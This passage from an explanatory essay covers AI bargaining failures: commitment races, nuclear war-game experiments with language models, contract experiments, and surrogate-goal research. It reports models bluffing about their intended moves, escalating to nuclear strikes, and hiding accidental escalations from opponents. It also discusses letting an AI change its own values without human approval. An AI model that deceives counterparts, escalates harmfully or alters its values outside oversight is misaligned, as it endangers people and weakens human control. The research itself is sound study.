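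This conclusion is weaker when the demands are more extreme. Suppose each side must demand either everything or nothing, and they share equally if both demand nothing. A side that gives in to a demand for everything now gets 0. If *D* is also 0, war is no worse than giving in, so neither side has any reason to hold back. With *D* at 200, each side demands everything 20 per cent of the time, war happens in 4 per cent of cases, and each side averages 40. Sides that reason perfectly can still lose a lot if giving in is almost as bad as fighting.

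Having more than two parties can also make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiators who can declare in each round that they will reject any offer below a chosen minimum. These declarations bind them only some of the time. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the negotiators waste some of the value. Equilibria without waste exist only if there are few enough negotiators and their declarations are reliable enough. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium avoids waste, perhaps because the others can leave out anyone who asks for too much. Superintelligences might not be able to rely on majority rule, since one that loses the vote could still go to war.

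### Commitments that can be taken back

As a precaution, each system could demand 60 per cent unless it verifies that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough. A system might expect its rival to exploit the exception by making a high demand, and so keep its own demand unconditional.

Suppose a party that backs down lowers its demand from 60 to 40. If both parties are willing to back down, they get 50 each. If only one is, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither is, they go to war. These are the payoffs of the original game, with a willingness to back down in place of a demand for 40, so revocable commitments leave the parties with the same problem.

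A party could instead promise to back down only if its rival is willing to do the same. It would then share equally with a flexible rival and would not reward a stubborn one. But it would still go to war with a rival that had already committed to never backing down. Kokotajlo adds that it takes time to work out which exceptions a commitment should contain. Meanwhile, the party may learn that some rival will never back down and be tempted to make an exception for that rival.

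Economists have studied commitments that parties can revoke at some loss. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes a 1982 result by Crawford, who showed that bargaining can fail when each party alone knows how much it would lose by backing down. If large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. Parties that can usually back down with little loss risk less by trying a tough demand, but occasionally both may find that they would lose too much by backing down.

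### Updateless decision theory

Another proposed solution, updateless decision theory, would remove the need to hurry. An agent using this theory, which Wei Dai introduced, follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned the facts of its situation.

The theory's best-known illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so you would want to commit to it. Once you see heads, paying only costs you money, and most people would be tempted to refuse. An updateless agent pays, even if it never made a commitment, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

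Such an agent might not need to race. It could think as long as it liked and, when a rival threatened it, ask what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew about the threat. If the best policy was to refuse, it would refuse. Rivals that could predict this would have no reason to threaten it.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) accepts that this could prevent some careless commitments. In the example of the two systems that punish bullying, each could recognise that it would have allowed for the other's bargaining rule if it had thought of that rule. But two updateless agents can still both demand 60. Each avoids basing its demand on the other's, because that would weaken its bargaining position, so both must again choose without knowing the other's choice. Each has a reason to be aggressive if it started out expecting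 its rival to yield, and the two may not have started with the same expectations.

Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, sees a basic trade-off. If A lets its demand depend on B's, it can avoid war by yielding when B is stubborn, but B can exploit this. Ignoring B's demand prevents the exploitation but risks war. A can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use, because B can still influence that choice if it depends on what A has learned about B.

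Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they will respond to it in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the earlier self still had to decide how to respond to a stubborn rival, and that the best response depends on how common it thought stubborn rivals were. Two agents with different starting beliefs could choose policies that lead to war.

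Greater intelligence may not help much with this. Soto points out that making a Go program stronger makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter systems may be better at cooperating, but also at getting a little more than their rivals. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

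Adopting the theory is also itself a large commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats a decision to follow it from now on as a commitment, and Kokotajlo says it is like making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless for the rest of his life, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to this.

### Committing only after careful thought

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligences would not have to rush to commit. The post is mainly about bargaining between distant civilisations that never exchange messages but can simulate each other. A superintelligence in this position has to settle its commitment before it simulates its rival and sees what the rival has committed to, and before its own thinking becomes too complicated for the rival to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so it can think carefully about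 what to demand.

In many thought experiments, the winner of a commitment race is too simple to respond to what others do. The 2025 post argues that real agents this simple would have no bargaining power unless a more intelligent agent had built them, in which case others could deal with the builder.

Two careful systems might still ask for slightly too much. The post suggests that they include a limited penalty in their commitments, so that a small overlap between their demands does not lead to war. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus another 0.5 per cent of the pie for every 1 per cent its own share falls short of 51.

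Both sides start with 50 per cent, and the first part of the penalty reduces this to 49. Each is now 2 per cent short of its demand, so each destroys another 1 per cent of the pie from the other's share, leaving 48. This makes the shortfall larger, so the penalty keeps growing, but by less each time. Both sides end up with 47 per cent.

The second part of the penalty discourages greed. Without it, a side could safely demand 70 per cent. It would get 70 from a rival that asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 against a rival that asked for 51. With the second part, if A raises its demand from 50 to 60 per cent against a rival that demands 50, both results fall from 50, A's to 40 and its rival's to 30.

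The same rule destroys much more if both sides make large demands. Two demands for 60 per cent would leave each side with 20, and two demands for 67 per cent would leave them with nothing. Even nothing is much better than a war worth −200 to each. According to the post, superintelligences would probably predict each other well enough to keep any overlap small.

The author became less confident within days, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because a system might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. On 16 April the author described a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose B refuses to yield to rivals that have made themselves rigid, except those that did so before they could have known about this exception.

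The exception seems to help B, because it avoids a war and can't have encouraged the rival, which didn't know about it. But if many systems make the same exception, rivals that rashly bind themselves will do well, and the race may begin again. One reader replied that refusing still punishes the decision to become rigid, even if the rigid system can no longer respond. The author thought this might be right. But the punishment works only if the rival could foresee the refusal when it made that decision, perhaps when it was much less capable.

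### Whether capable systems would race at all

Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival who seems committed. He thinks a sensible agent would refuse an unfair demand often enough to make it unprofitable, whichever side committed first. He is especially suspicious of the idea that an agent could win the larger share by being less able to think than its opponent.

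Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle the problem well. They would not look only at consequences in his narrow sense. But he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be like this. Under standard theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best response to what others do, and developers might build systems that follow these theories. A young system might also pick up the same habit from its surroundings, or get caught in a commitment race before it can improve its reasoning.

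It is also unclear what a sensible system should do instead. Yudkowsky says that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. Wei Dai has worked on it intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and thinks the answer might be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

According to DiGiovanni, a policy of refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness would prevent conflict only if nearly all capable agents followed it and agreed on what is fair, or if rivals always adapted to it. But, as with threats, each side has reason to ignore what the other would do.

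AI systems that succeed at other kinds of cooperation may still fail at this one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Two AI systems could solve this by each committing to cooperate if and only if the other makes the same commitment. In the demand game, both systems want to avoid war, but one prefers a split of 60 to 40 and the other prefers 40 to 60. DiGiovanni calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a collective action problem and the demand game a bargaining problem. Greater ability helps systems carry out a plan they agree on, but it doesn't determine which plan they should choose.

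Experience might not make their bargaining methods more alike either, because the best way to bargain depends on whom a system meets. A system that had dealt mostly with rivals who gave in might learn to make high demands, while one that had dealt with stubborn rivals might learn to be cautious. DiGiovanni also points out that a system doesn't need to be extremely good at bargaining to become powerful enough for its mistakes to matter.

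Neither DiGiovanni nor Kokotajlo expects disaster to be the most likely outcome. DiGiovanni thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of rivals will accept fair demands than unfair ones. Kokotajlo points out that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to build institutions that work at least as well, but still considers the risk unacceptably high.

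Kokotajlo also suggests that AI systems could find good ways to bargain before they think in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to. This would give the systems time to learn without pressure to yield. DiGiovanni would likewise leave the choice of a bargaining strategy to more capable systems, but wants people to make sure that early systems don't rule out safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off.

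Experiments can partly answer whether today's AI systems would make such mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they gather relevant information before making high-stakes decisions. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run these tests and which answers should count as clear mistakes.

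## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Many arguments for dividing the future assume that capable agents will reach a settlement before anyone carries out a threat. Nobody can test this on superintelligences, but researchers have had language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) threaten and bargain with one another.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, but peaceful actions remained more common, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapted the board game Diplomacy so that players also score points for looking after their own people. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to look for bargaining failures in that game and in Project Kahn, a newer experiment named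 after the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

### How Project Kahn works

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games that Payne ran for Project Kahn between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The two players led fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through a crisis such as a race for rare minerals or a test of an alliance. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

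On each turn, both models chose from the same 30 options without seeing the other's choice. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their original positions, and 11 applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other 10 involved nuclear weapons, from a vague warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

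Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It could also add a conditional threat. Its action didn't have to match its announcement, so Payne could measure how often the models bluffed. Claude did roughly what it had announced on 72 per cent of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75 per cent and Gemini on only 50 per cent. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once it moved well into the nuclear options, it usually escalated further than it had announced.

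### How opponents responded to threats

Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. After the other 208, it either escalated or carried on as before. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but this count doesn't separate escalation from no change. It also lacks a comparison with turns without threats.

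No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. The mildest option any of them chose was a return to the original positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

Threats that work this rarely would often be unprofitable for a threatener who carries them out when they fail. In Baumann's example, the threatener demands $1,000 and loses $500 if she presses a button. If her target paid 27 per cent of the time and she pressed the button after every refusal, she would lose about $95 per threat on average. But a threatener who never intends to press the button loses little by trying. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, often without following through, and its opponents learned to discount them.

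Escalating to nuclear weapons worked no better. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, which include warnings and demonstrations. For actions at the level of a nuclear strike or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95 per cent of games. An announcement by King's College London, where Payne works, instead describes these as games with threats of nuclear strikes. Payne counted every choice at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities, so the 95 per cent may include some games in which nuclear weapons were threatened but not used.

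| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of a nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

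Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks both resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear action one to three steps.

A deadline changed GPT-5.2's play more than any other model's. Without one, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one of these eight, it threatened Gemini with nuclear weapons on turn 18 but made only a conventional attack, and Gemini concluded that the threat was a bluff. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them to all-out war.

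Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rewarded harmless answers. If so, the training set a high threshold for violence without ruling it out. Payne can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

Two games in which a model played itself suggest that similarity alone doesn't guarantee restraint between AI systems, even if it helps them understand each other. When Claude played itself, the crisis had moved from conventional pressure to nuclear warnings by turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. One copy described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a large nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear warning. Each result comes from a single game, and the two games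 used different scenarios.

### What the rules rewarded

The rules explain much of this aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had reached the level of a nuclear strike. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths and ruined cities didn't affect the score. In several scenarios, Payne also told the models that backing down would be disastrous, and in one that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

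Territory was also zero-sum, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In the earlier model of war between two AI systems, both sides can gain from a deal because fighting destroys part of the prize. In Payne's game, fighting left all the territory intact, and the models could not make a binding agreement to divide it. A model that refused to concede was therefore not clearly turning down a deal that would have been better for both. The lack of concessions, though striking, is weak evidence that the models would miss a good settlement.

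Other games have the same problem. *Age of LLM* (2026), which presents a strategy game for pairs of language models, first interpreted its results as a failure of deterrence. It withdrew this interpretation because the game's rules, which keep missile launches secret, had largely produced the results.

Payne also had the models play two leaders, one described as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so a model might act recklessly because its character is reckless. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This supports the finding that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would act with goals of its own.

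The accidents provide better evidence about secrecy. They happened in 18 of 21 games, and only the side responsible knew its action was unintended. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none told them. Opponents usually took the accidents as deliberate aggression. An admission might not have helped, because a model that had escalated on purpose would also gain by calling the escalation an accident. AI systems that could inspect each other's records might be able to check such a claim, but Payne's models could not.

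### Do the results hold in other experiments?

Models look much less aggressive when they answer separate questions instead of playing a long game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five responses. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

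Even a small risk per choice adds up over many choices. In an average Project Kahn game, the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. Parties that share the future may face far more than 31 such choices.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. A party could learn little from a single test about how such a model would respond to a threat.

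### A game in which both sides gain from peace

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking an opponent that does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the opponent attacks. Both players do better if neither attacks than if both do. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini, 80 under each of four versions of the rules.

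| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81% |
| The same as the first version, but players know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| The same as the first version, but players can send public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, so most of these models never tested whether peace was possible. But the rate of war varied widely between models. Sonnet had no wars in the basic version, while GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games across all four versions.

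Some of the increase in wars with three players comes from having one more player who might attack, but that can't easily explain why Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to 6 in 20. A settlement between many superintelligences could also be more likely to fail than one between two, if a single attack were enough to end the peace.

Every game with a known number of rounds ended in war, as standard game theory predicts. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so both sides should attack then. In a ten-round game, neither side then has a reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning leads back to round one. Several models worked through this argument before attacking. Better reasoning can therefore make peace less likely under some rules. An agreement that fixed every party's share of the future on a known date might create a similar last round, unless something could still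 punish cheating afterwards.

The messages made war less common even though they were not binding. In Fearon's model, a statement that carries no penalty achieves nothing, because a weak party gains by pretending to be determined. Here both sides could gain from continued peace, so a message could help them settle on it. The messages mainly prevented mutual attacks, which fell from 27 to 7 in 80 games. Attacks by one side on a peaceful opponent did not fall, with 25 in games without messages and 27 in games with them.

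### Missing a deal that everyone would accept

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tests more directly whether agents settle. Three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and tried to get the best result for it. One copy requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. If any copy voted no, every group received a fallback payoff, the game's disagreement point.

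Two of the four possible plans would have made every group better off than the fallback. The model making the offer had access to all the payoffs and to the rule requiring three yes votes, yet the groups agreed on a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Random offers would have given them the chance to agree on such a plan in about half the games.

Ali then repeated the choice of offer, this time showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. The number of good agreements rose to 31 out of 60. The voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone and rejected all 83 that would have left a group worse off. So the deals failed because the proposer kept making offers that somebody was sure to refuse.

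None of the usual rational causes of war was present. The proposer knew the payoffs, power wasn't shifting, and nobody had made a rash commitment. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make such a simple mistake. But the result shows that a model can write fluently about negotiation and still fail to reach an obvious deal that benefits both sides.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali found that 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each of the 15 left one group worse off. When everyone had a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups. A party with a small share could therefore do worse under majority rule than with a veto, even though the veto often prevents agreement.

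### Contracts that bind both sides

Language models seem to cooperate much better when they can bind themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round without any help, the models consistently acted selfishly. The two remedies that worked best were a contract in which players agreed to pay each other depending on what they did, and a neutral mediator that could act for them.

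In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of models write their own contracts. The players crossed a board by paying coloured chips, and on most boards at least one of them needed chips that the other had. Either player could break a promise to pay for the other's later moves unless it was in a contract, which the game carried out automatically. Contracts led to better joint results than ordinary trading could achieve.

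Without contracts, the models did poorly on boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. This situation resembles a settlement between a strong party and a weak one. One type of contract let the weaker player promise some of its final points in return for help, which gave the stronger player a reason to cooperate. Such a contract would not help a weak party with nothing to offer.

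These contracts took effect only if both players agreed to them. A threatener can bind itself to do harm without the other side's consent, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make credible commitments could also enable extortion. The two contract experiments tested neither this danger nor a commitment race. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) deals with threats, but aims to redirect them towards something harmless.

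The models in all these experiments are far less capable than a superintelligence, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it is unclear how well evidence from current systems applies to later ones. Simple errors like those of Ali's proposer should become rarer as models improve. The wars in Chupilkin's ten-round games are harder to dismiss, because the models that started them correctly followed a standard argument.

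## Language-model agents taught to treat burned money as a loss

A party can prepare for threats without the other side's agreement, which a contract would require. It can give the AI agent that bargains for it a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless to give up. The agent protects this goal as strongly as the party's real one, and the party hopes threateners will target it instead.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he pays her $300. The advertisements would cost him $1,000 in sales. Bob has built his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to pay as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

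The table assumes that the agent pays 70 per cent of the time and that Alice carries out every threat that it refuses.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | Alice +$300, Bob −$300 | Alice +$300, Bob −$300 |
| The agent refuses | Alice −$100, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |
| Average | Alice +$180, Bob −$510 | Alice +$180, Bob −$210 |

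Bob's remaining $210 loss consists entirely of payments to Alice. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann accepts that the method does nothing to prevent such payments or to stop a malicious threatener from using them to become more powerful.

In the formula for the value of a share, a surrogate goal lowers *h*, the resources that others spend on executed threats against what the party values, but leaves *e*, the fraction lost to extortion, unchanged. Deflecting every executed threat would raise the value of the share in the earlier example from −0.057 to 0.243, and deflecting a fifth of them would raise it to just above zero. At a harm ratio of 100, the party would have to deflect a little over three quarters of executed threats to bring the share's value up to zero. A party that counts good and bad separately, with no limit on the bad, would have to deflect almost all of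 them.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later. Yudkowsky thought of something similar independently. Baumann's example is a person who fears death threats and decides to care intensely about preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Few humans could change their goals like this, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system from the start. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement.

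### What has to stay the same

Carrying out the new threat should be as difficult and risky for Alice as carrying out the old one. If it is easier or safer, perhaps because the old threat was a crime and burning money is not, she will make more threats. If it is harder or riskier, she will keep to the old one. Baumann adds that a goal which leaves threateners worse off gives them a reason to punish whoever adopts it. They would punish by harming the real goal, since only the prospect of that harm could have discouraged the change. One threat can also become easier than the other over time, for example if better mining made platinum cheap.

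If both threats cost Alice exactly the same, she has no reason to switch to the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the surrogate threat very slightly cheaper. If Bob's agent reacts to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, Alice gains 30 cents on average by switching.

The agent must also give in as often as before. If it gives in more often, Bob loses more to extortion. If it gives in less often to the new threat than to the old one, Alice will go back to the threat of advertisements.

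The two goals must be separate enough that one act can't violate both. Someone who fears for their life gains nothing from the surrogate goal of preventing murder, because a death threat targets both goals. Alice might also combine two unrelated threats to put more pressure on Bob. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that Alice can instead increase the pressure by threatening to burn more money or make a bigger sphere.

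Finally, the agent shouldn't waste effort on the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur, so a person who dreads them can otherwise live normally. Alternatively, an agent could care about the surrogate goal only when threatened, but it would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is often difficult.

### How the researchers tested it

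In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché, Sondej, Clifton and Conitzer published what appears to be the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats, and to otherwise behave as before.

The researchers used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something neither side cared about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed them twice and corrected most.

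In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, because an agent that always refuses already treats both kinds of threat alike. Others, including strong models, often gave in to ineffective threats as readily as to effective ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to yield to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones, so the models' original behaviour was partly a product of these instructions. The experiment tested whether a model could carry its response over from one threat to another, whether or not that response was wise.

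The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** told the model to treat a threatener's burning of $1,000 exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user, and gave examples.
- **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three-step scaffolding** divided the work between separate requests to the model. The first asked whether the text contained a threat by somebody to burn their own money. If so, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. The third asked for a response to the rewritten text, without mentioning surrogate goals.
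- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation** used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

The researchers measured success by collecting 20 answers to each threat. They compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results, so a perfect surrogate goal would score zero. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

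The researchers also had to correct for chance. If a model gave in to each threat exactly half the time, the observed rates in two sets of 20 answers would still typically differ by about 16 percentage points, and a perfect surrogate goal would seem faulty. They subtracted the error expected from chance, which is why some of their scores were slightly below zero.

### What worked

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, three-step scaffolding did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same for all the models on which the researchers could compare the methods, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

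| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Poor | Best | Close second |
| Responses to ordinary threats | Changed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Resistance to pointless threats | Varied between models | Good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
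| Scores on general ability tests | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation also did much better than a simple prompt. The ordinary three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5 because the model often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

GPT-3.5 learned better when trained on its own earlier answers than on answers from the more capable GPT-4. It learned the right behaviour from its own answers even though they discussed the ordinary threat and never mentioned burned money.

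The researchers looked for side effects in 1,216 situations in which somebody could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might spend its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Fine-tuning did worse than scaffolding in these situations. A likely reason is that the scaffold leaves any text without a surrogate threat unchanged, so the model responds as it normally would.

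Results were similar on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with the simple prompt, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but with the same prompt it became far less willing to say whether it agreed with statements about personality and values. On a test of truthfulness, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

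These results are good evidence that developers can give a language model the required behaviour without damaging its other abilities. But they come from old models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published, and newer models might need less help to follow a simple prompt.

The threats were also unusually easy to translate, because burning $100 and spending $100 on hostile advertisements differ only in what happens to the money. But Bob could answer real advertisements with his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A real attack might also draw in a third party who would ignore burned money. Most importantly, the experiment had no threateners who could choose their target, so it could not show whether Alice would switch.

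### Whether Alice would switch targets

Alice might keep threatening advertisements because of private information about what she would lose by carrying out the threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener with hidden losses, such as those from damage to her reputation or the reactions of third parties. Suppose that carrying out the advertising threat would lose Alice $400 in total if nobody could trace it to her and $1,000 if somebody could. The two cases are equally likely, and only she knows which applies. If the agent pays 70 per cent of the time, a demand for $300 is profitable only if a refusal would lose her less than $700, so she threatens Bob only in the $400 case.

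Setting the surrogate threat at $700, the average of the two costs, doesn't help Bob, because Alice still finds the advertisements cheaper in the only case in which she wants to threaten him. If he instead had his agent take the burning of $399 as seriously as the advertisements, Alice would switch to burning money, but she would also threaten him in the $1,000 case, so he would face twice as many demands.

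| | Bob's payments | Harm from advertisements | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threat costs $700 | $105 | $150 | $255 |
| Surrogate threat costs $399 | $210 | $0 | $210 |

Bob gains from the cheaper surrogate threat here because the advertisements would cost him $1,000. If they would cost him only $600, his average loss would rise from $195 to $210. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping a strong bargaining position. The trade-off favours surrogate goals most when the harm ratio is high.

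Alice must also believe that the agent treats burned money as a loss. Observers usually infer what others value from what they do; someone who often takes trouble to avoid death evidently wants to live. But a well-designed surrogate goal has almost no effect on everyday behaviour, so Alice would see little sign of it. The agent could spend some resources on the goal to convince her, but it was supposed to avoid that waste. Once the agent has the goal, it also has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling others invites threats. Bob would therefore do better to announce the change before he makes it.

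AI systems might overcome this problem by inspecting each other's code. A three-step scaffold may be easier to check than a fine-tuned model, since its instructions state which threats it treats as equal. Alice would still need proof that Bob's agent uses that scaffold. If she doesn't believe it does, she threatens to run advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals may not deflect threats from values that several parties share. Suppose Bob and Carol both care about animals but have chosen different surrogate goals. A threat to mistreat animals pressures both of them, while a threat against either surrogate goal pressures only one, so Alice may prefer to threaten the animals. Baumann would like parties with similar real goals to choose similar surrogate goals. But parties that can't communicate might fail to coordinate, and each might gain by choosing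 an unusual surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats.

### An owner with less to fear

Once Alice threatens only to burn money, Bob loses nothing when his agent refuses, so he may be tempted to make it refuse more often. If it paid only 20 per cent of the time, Alice would lose $20 on average by threatening to burn $100. She would go back to threatening advertisements if she still expected the agent to pay 70 per cent of the time to prevent them.

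Bob could make the agent tougher against both threats, but this is dangerous if some threateners ignore surrogate goals. If Alice kept threatening advertisements and the agent paid only 20 per cent of the time, Bob's average loss would rise from $510 to $860. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. The problem can arise without anyone planning it, because if owners with stubborn agents do better for a while, others may copy them without thinking about surrogate goals.

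One safeguard is to give the agent its surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly it should bargain, and then leave that decision to the agent. Unlike Bob, the agent would mind if Alice burned her money, so it would not want to provoke her. If Bob fixes the bargaining policy first, he does so with nothing at stake in the surrogate threats.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. To keep an AI system under control, they might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal in its dealings with other AI systems. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans.

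### Changing one's own goals to resist blackmail

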